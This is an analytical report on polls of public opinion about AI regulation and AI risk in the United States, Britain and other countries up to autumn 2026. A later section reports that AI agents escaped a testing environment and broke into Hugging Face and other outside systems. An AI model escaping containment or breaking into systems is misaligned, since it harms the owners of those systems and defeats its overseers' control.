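### The institute's reply

The institute answers such criticism by pointing to the variety of ways it words its questions. In June 2026 it asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. Oversight beat the alternative by at least five to two each time. The institute also publishes its toplines, so readers can check the wording. That makes it more open than many poll sponsors, though readers can't tell from toplines whether any other polls went unpublished.

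The eight framings make it unlikely that a single loaded phrase produced the majority. They are weaker evidence of the exact level of support, because the institute wrote all eight and most mention dangers or safety checks.

The AI Policy Institute says it used split samples, in which different groups of respondents see different versions of a question. But its *AI Toplines* (2026) gives separate sample sizes for two questions about past votes and party leanings, and not for the eight framings. Everyone appears to have answered all eight in the same order. Someone who had just supported government testing might support formal review to stay consistent. Splitting the sample, as YouGov did for its pause question, would have prevented this.

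## Support for regulation in media and university surveys

Pollsters that don't campaign on AI also find large majorities for regulating it. Where they repeated a question, support mostly held steady or rose. Among local elected officials in the United States, support for regulation rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023. Public support for government tests of AI programs that make important decisions about people's lives was 81% in early 2024 and 79% in summer 2025. But few Americans treat AI as a priority. In each of the first seven months of 2026, no more than 1% named technology when Gallup asked for the country's most important problem.

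### The Fox News polls

Fox News surveys about 1,000 registered voters at a time. A Democratic and a Republican polling firm direct the surveys jointly, which gives some protection against slanted wording. Fox has asked about AI since April 2023 but has repeated few of its questions. In this table, the first three rows are trend questions and the other four appear only once:

| Answer | April 2023 | June 2025 | December 2025 | January 2026 | May 2026 |
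| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confident that the federal government can regulate AI properly | 39% | 38% | – | 36% | – |
| AI is a good thing for society | 38% | 43% | – | – | – |
| AI is a bad thing for society | 46% | 47% | – | – | – |
| Federal regulation of AI is important | 76% | – | – | – | – |
| Prefer careful development to staying ahead of countries like China | – | – | about 80% | – | – |
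| Federal action on AI regulation is urgent | – | – | – | – | 77% |
| Protecting the public should come before promoting innovation | – | – | – | – | 80% |

Fox News published the first wave (Fox News, 2023), the June 2025 wave and the January wave (Fox News, 2026). Balara (2026) reported the May results in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*.

In Fox polls, confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI fell by 3 points in almost three years. The margin of error for that change is 4.2 points, so confidence may not have fallen at all. Live interviewers questioned everyone by phone in 2023, but a quarter of the January 2026 sample answered online after receiving a text message. If those people were 12 points less likely to express confidence online than they would have been by phone, the change in method alone would account for the drop.

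The total held steady, but the parties switched positions. Fox News reported that in April 2023, when Joe Biden was president, Republicans doubted the government's ability more than Democrats did. By June 2025, under Donald Trump, 52% of Republicans were confident, compared with 30% of Democrats. As with Pew's similar question, the answers partly depend on which party holds the presidency.

The 76% who called regulation important in 2023 and the 77% who called it urgent in 2026 are not directly comparable. The 2023 figure combines "very" and "somewhat" important, while the 2026 figure combines "extremely" and "very" urgent, so a voter with a mild preference for regulation would count toward the first and probably not the second. Demand may therefore have grown stronger despite the similar totals, but "important" and "urgent" differ too much to be sure. The 2026 figure could also include voters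 who called federal action urgent because they wanted Congress to block state AI laws.

In December 2025, Fox News found 63% of voters extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points from two years earlier, with a margin of error of about 4 points for the change. Among voters under 30, the rise was 13 points. People were also using AI much more. In a May 2023 poll by Fox News (2023), a quarter of voters said they had ever used a tool like ChatGPT, and by December 2025 almost half used AI at least monthly. As in Pew's surveys, overall worry did not fall as more people used AI.

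In a January 2026 Fox poll, about 60% of voters said the use of AI was moving too fast, 30% said the pace was right and 6% said it was too slow. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey, 49% said AI development was too fast, but about a fifth of respondents took no position, compared with very few in the Fox poll. Among people with an opinion, the share saying "too fast" was about 60% in 2023 and 62% in 2026. The apparent 11-point rise is therefore mostly a fall in the number of people without a view, which could itself be due to differences in the samples and questions. TechRadar's *Most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast* reports a higher figure of 71%, but it comes from a single Economist/YouGov poll.

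### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Most polls of the general public on regulation began after ChatGPT's release, so they can't show how it changed opinion. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) allows a before-and-after comparison among local officials. It surveyed 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023, with the same questions both times, including whether they agreed that "AI should be regulated by the government".

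| Agree that the government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All officials | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

The 18-point rise is about three times its margin of error. The increase among Republicans would also be well outside its margin if about 200 of them answered each time, while the increase among Democrats would be just outside its margin. Support among Republican officials rose from a minority to a majority, and the gap between the parties fell from 32 points to 16.

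As support for regulation grew, the share of officials expecting AI's overall impact up to 2100 to be negative also rose, from 35% to 55%. Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that other events of that year could have contributed. The second wave also began within weeks of the open letter calling for a pause, when alarm may have been unusually high. Without a third wave, the survey can't show whether support stayed at 74%.

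In a Monmouth University poll of the public in January 2023, 55% were at least somewhat worried that intelligent machines could one day threaten the human race's existence, up from 44% in 2015 (Monmouth University, 2023). The question measured fear rather than support for regulation, but its baseline is unusually early. Some of the growth in existential worry therefore came before GPT-4 and the open letter. Worry was higher among people 55 and over (61%) than among those under 35 (46%). YouGov found the opposite age pattern three months later, which is another reason to doubt that young adults started out as the most fearful group.

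Hatz and colleagues thought it reasonable to expect further large jumps in support for regulation as AI advances. Later polls of the public provide a partial test of this expectation, which is roughly the opposite of habituation.

### Support after people hear both sides

The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland surveyed the public on specific proposals in February 2024 and again from 30 July to 7 August 2025. OpenAI released GPT-4o and o1 between the two surveys, and DeepSeek released R1. Support for regulation did not jump:

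| Proposal | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI programs must pass a government test before use | 81% | 79% |
| The government may audit programs already in use | 77% | 78% |
| Companies must disclose how they trained a program if the government asks | 72% | 74% |
| Ban deepfakes in political advertisements | 84% | 80% |
| Require labels on deepfakes shared publicly | 83% | 80% |
| Seek a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons | 81% | 74% |

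The figures come from the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Support barely changed for the first three proposals, which concern programs that make decisions in areas such as hiring, banking, healthcare and criminal justice. The margin of error for a change is about 3.5 points, so the fall in support on deepfake advertisements is borderline, while the fall on autonomous weapons clearly exceeds the margin.

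However, the two surveys sampled different populations. Program for Public Consultation's *Survey on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sampled 3,610 registered voters, while the 2025 survey sampled 1,202 adults, whether registered or not. If 70% of adults are registered and their support for the weapons treaty stayed at 81%, support among unregistered adults would have to be about 58% to bring the total down to 74%. A 23-point gap is possible but large, so some of the fall is probably real. For deepfake advertisements, a 13-point gap would be enough to explain the whole fall.

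Two survey waves also can't show how opinion changed between them. YouGov's measure of extinction concern fell and then recovered over roughly the same period, and support for regulation could have done so too.

The Maryland surveys are a better test of how firm support is. Respondents read a briefing, then rated how convincing they found arguments for and against each proposal before giving their own position. Experts from both sides had reviewed the material to check that it was balanced and made the strongest case for each position.

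Each argument against regulating decision-making programs, including the warning that too much caution would hurt innovation, convinced 59% to 69% of respondents. Each argument in favour convinced 77% to 84%, so at least 36% of respondents found arguments on both sides convincing. Even so, 79% supported testing before use, including 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats.

Support therefore probably doesn't depend on people being unaware of the opposing arguments. But respondents read a balanced briefing once, whereas in a political campaign one side may spend far more and party leaders tell their supporters what to think. The respondents also came from opt-in panels. The proposals they backed deal with discrimination, security flaws and fake videos, so the results don't measure how firmly people would support limits on the most powerful AI systems.

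Some evidence suggests that support for regulation in general rose later. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in October 2026 that 66% wanted more regulation, up from 60% in December 2025, while 12% wanted less. Each poll had about 1,000 respondents, so the margin of error for the 6-point change would be 4 points before any design effect. Navigator also publishes advice on political messages, so it is less detached than a university, but this matters more for the level of support than for the change. One poll came before the attacks by AI agents in summer 2026 and the other came after, so they can't show whether the rise began before the attacks.

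### Who wants more regulation

In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey of February and March 2026, 65% of respondents said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% said it had done about the right amount, and 8% said it had done too much. The center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports that 77% of Democrats, 72% of independents and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little.

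People who were pessimistic about AI were the most likely to want more regulation. Among those who expected AI's impact on the country to be very negative, 83% said the government had done too little, compared with 57% of those who expected equally positive and negative effects and 43% of those who expected a very positive impact. The last group was only 7% of the sample, or about 90 people, so its figure could be off by 10 points. Even so, many people who are optimistic about AI evidently want more regulation.

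*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used the Sentience Institute's 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey to examine what predicts support for regulation. People who saw more risk in AI or trusted the government more tended to support both softer measures, which slow development, and stronger ones, which ban advanced AI outright. People who trusted AI companies or the technology itself were less inclined to support restrictions.

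Democrats' confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI fell sharply after 2024, but in early 2026 they were still much more likely than Republicans to say the government had done too little. If trust in government drove support for regulation, Democrats' support should have fallen too. Their growing concern about AI may have outweighed their loss of trust. They may also have been thinking of regulation by a future government they would trust more.

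The link with trust doesn't appear in every survey either. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 and found no significant association between support for regulation and trust in either government or technology firms. They asked whether "AI requires regulation", which is much milder than a ban, so people may need less trust in government to agree with it. Both studies found that people who saw more risk in AI were more supportive. This suggests that a large change in concern would move support in the same direction, although comparing people at one date can't prove it.

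### Safety or a lead over China

Opponents of strict rules often argue that they would let China overtake the United States. Fox's December 2025 question mentioned China but didn't say that the United States would lose its lead by being cautious. Change Research, a polling firm, raised that possibility in a survey of 2,702 registered voters from 3 to 7 April 2026. Swartz (2026) reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* that a majority preferred stricter rules even if they might let China take the lead. Among Republicans, more supported regulation than opposed it.

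Change Research had found a similar majority in March 2025, but its question asked about American companies becoming less competitive globally rather than about a Chinese lead, so the two polls don't show a trend. A majority in the March poll also supported keeping America's lead and slowing China's development of AI, so preferring rules doesn't mean that voters are indifferent to China.

A differently worded question produced the opposite result. ITIF (2024), a technology policy think tank, found that 43% of Americans preferred staying at the technological frontier, 35% preferred developing AI responsibly even if countries like China took the lead, and 22% chose neither. The question is not obviously more slanted than the others, although ITIF has a stake in the issue and the director of its Center for Data Innovation complained that the media often vilify AI and its makers. The wording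 presents the downside of caution more bluntly than Change Research's question, which used the word "potentially", and it makes the alternative to caution sound attractive.

Support for caution over competition thus ranges from about a third to four-fifths, depending on how pollsters describe each side. In Fox's December poll, which named China, voters under 30 were more likely to favour the careful approach than those 65 and over. In May 2026, when Fox asked about protecting the public or promoting innovation, 88% of voters 65 and over put protection first, compared with 66% of those under 30. The reference to China may have made older voters more inclined to favour speed, though other differences between the questions could also explain the reversal.

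People can also want AI development to slow down while wanting their own country to lead it. In a September 2026 poll of 2,051 adults, CBS News found that most thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, but Americans generally wanted development to slow down and very few wanted to stop it. An international agreement could in principle satisfy both wishes, but Balara's report on the May Fox poll shows voters split, with 51% wanting the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49% wanting it to act alone. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, and six in ten Republicans opposed it.

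Lundgren and Tallberg ran a conjoint experiment, a method that depends less on how a single trade-off is described. Respondents chose between two invented proposals that varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, relied on government or companies, and worked at the national or international level. Across the seven countries, people chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation.

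That gap understates the preference, because in about half of the pairs both proposals had the same aim. Let q be the share who choose the safety proposal when the two aims differ. If the aims varied independently and equally often, respondents would choose safety proposals at a rate of 0.25 + 0.5q and innovation proposals at a rate of 0.75 − 0.5q. The gap is then

(0.25 + 0.5q) − (0.75 − 0.5q) = q − 0.5

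A gap of 0.12 means that about 62% would choose safety when the proposals differed on it. The United States was among the countries with the strongest preference, so its figure is probably higher, but it would have to be far above the average to match the 80% in Fox's direct questions. People in the experiment weighed three features at once, so each one mattered less to their choice, as it would in a debate over a real law.

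American respondents also preferred government authority to self-regulation by companies. They had no clear preference between national and international rules, which fits the even split in the Fox poll.

### Why a popular policy can be a low priority

Gallup measures salience by asking an open question: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Interviewers then sort the answers into categories. In Gallup's *Consumption Habits* (2026), a July survey of 1,200 adults, 28% named an economic problem and 28% named the government or poor leadership. AI had no category of its own, and the nearest one, "advancement of computers/technology", was at 1% in April and below 0.5% in the other six months from January to July.

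Gallup may have counted some answers about AI under other categories, such as unemployment (1% in July) or other non-economic problems (4%). Even if all those answers were about AI, the total would be only about 5%, close to the 6% of voters in The Argument's poll who put AI among their top two issues. Gallup finished interviewing on 19 July, too early for that month's attack on Hugging Face to have had much effect.

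The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 came after the attacks had been in the news for months. In the AP Voter Poll, about 4 in 10 voters called the economy the most important issue and about 3 in 10 chose the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026). Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026) reports that about 6 in 10 voters thought AI would do more to hurt society than help it, but only about a quarter called it a "crucial" factor.

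The AP poll's figure of a quarter is far higher than Gallup's 1% because the AP poll let voters rate AI separately from other issues. A voter could call AI, prices and healthcare all crucial, but people asked an open question about the most important problem usually name only one or two. The 77% who called federal action urgent in Fox's poll were also rating AI separately. When Fox asked voters in June 2025 for their first reaction to AI, without giving them a list, only 2% mentioned a need for regulation.

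Poll respondents can support a rule without giving up anything else they want. A voter who wants AI companies to test their systems but cares most about grocery prices is counted in the 80% who support safety rules, but not in the share who name AI as the top problem. Even if everyone in The Argument's 6% favoured such rules, they would make up only about one in thirteen supporters. The other supporters might vote for a candidate who opposes the rules but promises lower prices.

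An issue also has little influence on votes when people see no difference between the parties. Respondents to the Annenberg survey were asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have handled eight policy areas better or worse than Trump. On AI regulation, 24% said "about the same", the highest share for any of the eight. Democrats and Republicans still differed widely, with 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans saying Harris would have done better, but this gap was the smallest in the survey. Broad agreement on regulation may therefore be part of the reason the issue rarely decides votes.

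Gallup's question is a poor test of whether the public got used to AI, because the share was already close to zero and could hardly fall. It could have risen, but it did not through July. Navigator Research found in October that Americans increasingly wanted the president and Congress to prioritize AI, although inflation and the economy still ranked higher.

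## Britain and other countries

AI companies release most of their models worldwide at about the same time, so a release that changes opinion should change it in several countries, while a change that comes from American politics should appear mainly in the United States. The jump in concern in 2023 was international. The share of Britons who picked AI as one of the most likely causes of human extinction rose from 7% in early 2022 to 17% in 2023. In a survey of dozens of countries, the share of people nervous about AI products rose from 39% to 52%. Neither figure was higher in 2025 than in 2023. The growing gap between left and right, however, looks mostly American.

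The test can't separate the effect of releases from that of other influences that cross borders. The Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction made headlines in Britain too, and the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, responded to it. American politics can also affect opinion abroad. Pew Research Center found that Europeans who support right-wing populist parties were more likely than others to trust the United States to regulate AI.

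### YouGov's British list of threats

Since 2016, YouGov has asked Britons to choose from a list up to three causes they think are most likely to bring about human extinction. Unlike YouGov's American question on extinction, the series includes results from before ChatGPT's release.

| Wave | Robots or AI | Nuclear war | Climate change | Pandemic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 5% | 38% | 31% | 27% |
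| 21 to 23 January 2022 | 7% | 43% | 42% | 30% |
| February 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine | 7% | 61% | 41% | – |
| Spring 2023 | 17% | 55% | 38% | 29% |
| August 2025, range across nine countries | 9–16% | 53–65% | – | – |

The 2016 results for the other threats come from YouGov's *Nearly four in ten people think that nuclear weapons are the most*. The January 2022 results come from YouGov (2022), which surveyed 1,747 adults. YouGov (2023) reported the earlier figures for AI and the jump to 17%.

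The rise from 5% to 7% over more than five years is about as large as its margin of error. The 10-point rise by spring 2023 is nearly four times its margin, if the 2023 wave was about as large as the one in January 2022 and had a design effect of 1.5. AI was the only cause on the list that more people picked in 2023 than in February 2022. The 15 months between those waves are too long to tie the rise to ChatGPT or any other single event.

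The share of people who thought an extinction event was likely in their lifetime stayed between 9% and 11%. AI had moved up the list of possible causes, but it was still far behind nuclear war, climate change and pandemics.

In YouGov's *English-speaking western countries more negative about AI than western Europeans*, between 9% and 16% of people in each of nine countries, including Britain, picked AI in August 2025. Britain's share was therefore at least one percentage point lower than in 2023, although OpenAI had since released GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-5. A share of 16% would be indistinguishable from the 2023 figure, while 9% would mean that most of the 2023 rise had disappeared.

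### Whether other threats crowd out AI

Unlike YouGov's American trend question, the British question gives respondents three choices from a list of threats that includes AI. A war could therefore lower the share who choose AI even if people feared AI as much as before.

The invasion of Ukraine was a natural test of this. YouGov found that the share picking nuclear war rose by 18 points within weeks, while the shares for all other causes stayed effectively unchanged. One reason is that many people don't use all three choices. In January 2022, the shares for all causes added up to 203%, and 14% of respondents said they didn't know. The rest picked 203/86, or about 2.4, causes on average, so at least three in ten of them picked fewer than three and could have added another without dropping one.

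The test is weak evidence about AI in particular, because so few people had picked AI to begin with. Even if all 18 points had come from the other causes in proportion to their shares, AI would have lost only 7 × 18/160, or 0.8 points. Starting from 17%, it would have lost about 2 points. Competition of that kind could explain a fall from 17% to 15% or 16% by 2025, but not a fall to 9%, unless people who pick AI are unusually likely to drop it.

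AI's share could also have risen in 2023 because fewer people picked nuclear war and climate change than the year before. But even fewer had picked nuclear war in January 2022 (43%), when AI was at 7%, so a lower share for other threats evidently isn't enough by itself to make more people pick AI.

YouGov also asked whether the government should be developing "realistic contingency plans" for each of several threats, so respondents didn't have to choose between them. Support for planning against robots and AI rose from 27% in 2016 to 43% in January 2022 and 64% in 2023. This milder concern was therefore growing by about 3 points a year well before ChatGPT, and then rose by 21 points in little more than a year. Support for planning against meteorites, volcanoes and pandemics rose by only 3 to 5 points over the same period, so a general rise in support for planning explains little of the jump.

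### How much the British wording matters

In August 2025, YouGov found that 16% of Americans picked AI from this list, close to the 17% of Britons who did so two years earlier. Far more Americans say they are concerned when asked about AI alone. The low British figures therefore result mainly from how the question is asked, and don't show that Britons are less concerned than Americans.

A British question closer to the American one confirms this. In December 2025, YouGov polled 1,287 UK adults and found 75% concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity, including 29% who were very concerned. Four months earlier, at most 16% had picked AI from the list. But "a threat to humanity" is milder than "the end of the human race", so the 75% doesn't show that Britons were more afraid than Americans.

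Even fewer people name AI when they are not given a list to choose from. Rethink Priorities (2024) asked British adults to name, in their own words, the three factors most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years, and about 9% named AI. Climate change came first with 58%, ahead of nuclear weapons with 42%. In YouGov's 2023 poll, which used a list, nuclear weapons ranked ahead of climate change, perhaps because people given a list consider dangers they would otherwise have forgotten.

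British voters differ by party on the list much as Americans do, with the left picking climate change more often and AI less often. In January 2022, 10% of Conservative voters and 6% of Labour voters picked AI, while 30% of Conservatives and 61% of Labour voters picked climate change.

### British opinion after 2023

Other British series show little change or a slow rise in worry. In May 2023, 17% of Britons told YouGov that their first thought about AI was the risk to human survival. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* put the share at 18% that autumn, in the week when the British government hosted an international summit on AI safety. The share hardly changed despite a second round of heavy coverage five months after the first. In both polls, about half of Britons thought first of everyday effects such as jobs.

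Public First repeated its British survey in 2024 with more than 2,000 adults. According to ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI, But Worried About Jobs* (2024), curiosity was still the most common feeling about AI, but worry, anxiety and fear had increased since 2023. Over roughly the same period, Gallup's measure of harm and YouGov's measure of extinction concern both fell in the United States. If AI releases had caused the American declines, concern should have fallen somewhat in Britain too. However, this is weak evidence against that explanation because the survey questions differ and the comparison relies on one British survey.

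In the longest comparison, from October 2023 to June 2026, the share of UK adults who saw more risks than benefits in AI rose from 48% to 52%, and the share who saw more benefits fell from 38% to 34%, according to tothemaonline's *4 στους 10 γυρίζουν την πλάτη στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek news report on research by King's College London and Responsible AI UK. With 2,000 people per wave and a design effect of 1.5, the margin of error for a change would be 3.8 points, so both 4-point shifts are only just outside it.

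Personal expectations changed even less. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2025) found in August 2025 that 41% of adults thought AI would benefit them, a share it described as broadly stable since November 2023. As in YouGov's American surveys, people can become more pessimistic about AI in general without expecting it to affect them personally any worse.

In September 2026, after a week of warnings about AI, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry about AI's impact, which covers jobs and privacy as well as extinction. On 10 September, YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026) introduced a different wording for extinction, asking whether the end of all human life was a "realistic or unrealistic prospect".

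Britons support AI regulation about as much as Americans do. In a September Opinium poll, 69% of UK adults wanted more regulation of AI and 6% wanted less, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. Navigator Research's October figures for Americans were 66% and 12%. Most Britons already supported regulation before the summer's attacks by AI agents. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reports a King's College London survey from May in which two-thirds wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development.

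In the Opinium poll, almost one in four Britons also said they had stopped using AI or cut back because of the recent warnings. The warnings may not have been the real reason, because King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026), published in July, had already found that 42% said they deliberately limited their use, largely because of privacy and security.

### The Ipsos AI Monitor

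Ipsos has asked people in many countries the same questions about AI every year since 2022. The first wave came before ChatGPT. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, gives the average share who agreed with each statement:

| Statement about AI products and services | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| They make me nervous | 39% | 52% | 50% | 52% |
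| They have more benefits than drawbacks | 52% | 54% | 55% | 59% |
| They will profoundly change my daily life in the next 3–5 years | 60% | 66% | 66% | 67% |

The 13-point jump in nervousness is almost the same size as the 14-point jump Pew found in the United States between December 2022 and summer 2023, and both series then stayed level. This is good evidence that something international caused most of the American jump, and that the plateau afterwards wasn't unique to Americans.

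Ipsos changed its set of countries over the years, which can shift the average even if nobody changes their mind, but this can't plausibly explain the jump from 39% to 52%. If the countries already in the survey had stayed at 39%, new countries would have had to make up at least a fifth of the total, with every respondent in them nervous. The later changes of 2 points may be due entirely to which countries took part.

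Nervousness and optimism about AI both rose in 2025, so nervousness is a poor measure of opposition. The Ipsos question about nervousness also doesn't mention extinction. Ipsos finished its 2025 survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries on 4 April, too early to test whether the rise in American concern about extinction between March and June 2025 also happened elsewhere.

Some changes were specific to certain countries. Between 2024 and 2025, nervousness about AI rose by 14 points in India, compared with 2 or 3 points on average. From 2022 to 2025, the share who saw more benefits than drawbacks grew by 12 points in Germany and 10 in France, but only 5 in Great Britain. People in these countries had access to many of the same models, so new releases alone can't account for these differences.

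The countries whose views on AI differ most from those of the United States are mostly in Asia. China and Indonesia had the highest shares of people excited about AI, and fewer than half of people there were nervous. Britain was among the most nervous countries, with two-thirds of people nervous, according to Briefly's *English-speaking countries more nervous about rise of AI, polls suggest*. American unease is therefore not unusual among English-speaking countries.

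In the countries Ipsos surveyed, Americans were the least likely to trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly. In the United States 31% did, compared with 54% on average and 81% in Singapore.

### Pew's 25-country survey

Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) uses stronger samples but has only one wave, so it can show how countries differ but not how opinion changed. Interviewers questioned nationally representative samples totaling 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025, by phone in wealthier countries such as Britain and Japan and face to face in others such as India and Indonesia.

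According to the South African news site IT-Online, 55% of respondents in the median country had at least some trust in their own country to regulate AI effectively, and 32% did not. In the United States, 47% had little or no trust. Trust was highest in India, at 89%, and lowest in Greece, at 22%. Ipsos did not include Greece in 2025, which helps explain why the United States came last in its ranking.

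These differences probably reflect people's views of governments more than their views of AI. Pew Research Center found that people who viewed the European Union, the United States or China favourably were also more likely to trust it to regulate AI. Americans' answers on this subject also changed with the presidency.

### Party differences outside the United States

Of the changes in American opinion, the widening gap between liberals and conservatives on extinction risk is the most likely to have domestic causes. Evidence from other countries supports this, though most of it comes from a single date.

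In mid-September 2026, Public First polled more than 2,000 people in each of six countries for Politico. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, says that 55% to 65% of respondents in each country saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and 45% to 51% preferred a pause in development. The American figures, 63% and 48%, are inside both ranges, so the overall level of alarm was not specific to the United States. Americans were more likely to give the most extreme answer. In the United States, 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, compared with a six-country average of 12%, which implies an average of about 11% in the other five.

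The same report describes wariness as common across party lines in Europe and Canada, and political differences as more visible in the United States. Clubic's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l'humanité* reports that 56% of French people who planned to vote for the left-wing Nouveau Front populaire supported a pause, compared with 48% of those who planned to vote for the right-wing Rassemblement national. In the United States, The Blaze reported 58% on the left and 44% on the right. The comparison is rough, but the American gap of 14 points is nearly twice the French gap of 8 points. The French gap would be close to sampling error if each French group had about 400 people.

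TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* reports that 59% of Britons viewed AI companies unfavourably in a YouGov survey, with little difference between supporters of different parties. The gap by AI use was large, with 34% of daily users and 76% of non-users holding an unfavourable view. Daily use may make people more favourable, or people who already dislike the companies may avoid their products.

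## The polls of autumn 2026, after AI agents broke into real systems

Polls taken in September 2026, two months after the first disclosures that AI agents had broken into outside computer systems, found that most Americans were worried about human survival. In one poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. In another, 73% were concerned that it could threaten human survival. Neither question has an earlier result for comparison, so these polls can't show whether worry rose. The best before-and-after comparison is from Quinnipiac University, which found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as the 55% in March.

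### From the first disclosures to the White House accord

In July, OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little human direction, had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reported in October that agents from major firms had breached the websites of private companies, research institutions and several government agencies. In September, current and former Anthropic employees warned that AI could kill everyone, and Elon Musk and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development. President Trump dismissed the warnings. OpenAI cancelled the October release of a new model over safety concerns. On 29 September, major AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that calls for internal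 and external reviews.

Several national polls fell in the sixteen days before the accord. These are the four main ones:

| Field dates | Poll | Adults | Stated margin of error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13 to 15 September | Politico/Public First | 2,064 | 2.2 points |
| 16 to 18 September | CBS News/YouGov | 2,051 | 2.5 points |
| 24 to 27 September | Quinnipiac University | 1,202 | – |
| 24 to 28 September | AP-NORC | 2,140 | 2.9 points |

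YouGov ran its poll for The Economist from 18 to 21 September, between the CBS and Quinnipiac polls, and found a wide partisan gap in how serious people think AI's risks are.

All of these polls came after the July disclosures and the company heads' first calls for a slowdown, so they cannot separate the effect of the break-ins from the effect of those calls. That would take a poll from August, when people could have heard about the Hugging Face attack but not yet about the calls for a slowdown.

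The margins of error in the table don't seem directly comparable. Politico's 2.2 points matches the margin for a simple random sample of 2,064 people, so it seems not to account for weighting. AP-NORC's margin is larger, despite a slightly larger sample, because it includes a design effect of about 1.9. With the same design effect, Politico's margin would be about 3 points.

### What the September polls found

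Politico's poll found that the parties' voters differed less on how dangerous AI is than on what to do about it. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 60% of Trump's. In each group, 17% called this outcome almost certain. Most of the gap came from the share who saw a "significant" risk, which was 26% among Harris voters and 17% among Trump voters.

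Harris voters favoured a pause in AI development by 58% to 28%. Trump voters were split, with 44% for a pause and 40% for continuing. If the sample included about 600 Trump voters, the margin of error on that 4-point lead is about 7 points, so either side could have been ahead.

The Blaze also reported that 22% of all respondents didn't know whether they wanted a pause, compared with 16% of Trump voters and 13% of Harris voters. If those voters made up about six in ten respondents, then about a third of everyone else didn't know. The lead for a pause could therefore grow or shrink in a real debate, depending on how many undecided people picked a side and which one they picked.

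The CBS News poll found broadly similar concern, with most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. CBS News concluded that pessimism about AI outweighed optimism, although people were hopeful about scientific advances. "Most" means only that the share was above half, so the finding is compatible with Politico's 63% and Quinnipiac's 73% but doesn't confirm either figure.

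Some of that pessimism was older than the break-ins. In a CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,064 adults from 13 to 15 May, two-thirds thought government policy would probably or certainly not make sure people use AI appropriately. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) also reported that a majority expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs, as a majority had over the past year.

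The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled adults through NORC's probability panel. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to make sure AI stays under human control.

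About as many people said the same about protecting workers, so losing control of AI did not stand out as the top worry. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the AP that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and he also brought up the film "Terminator", in which robots set out to kill everyone. When someone like him tells a pollster he is concerned about AI in general, the answer doesn't show which of the two he means.

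### Quinnipiac's earlier polls

Quinnipiac has the only question in the four main polls with a published trend across the break-ins. Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) asked it in April 2025, when one of the university's researchers noted that people on lower incomes tended to see AI as a threat and people on higher incomes as a benefit. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) lists the questions that it repeated in March 2026, including one on job security that dates from 2023:

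| Answer | May 2023 | April 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | – | 44% | 55% | 53% |
| AI will do more good than harm in my daily life | – | 38% | 34% | 34% |
| AI will do more harm than good in education | – | 54% | 64% | – |
| The government is not doing enough to regulate AI | – | 69% | 74% | – |
| AI will reduce the number of job opportunities | – | 56% | 70% | – |
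| The people leading AI development do not represent my interests | – | 37% | 47% | – |
| Concerned that AI may make my job obsolete (employed adults) | 24% | 21% | 30% | – |

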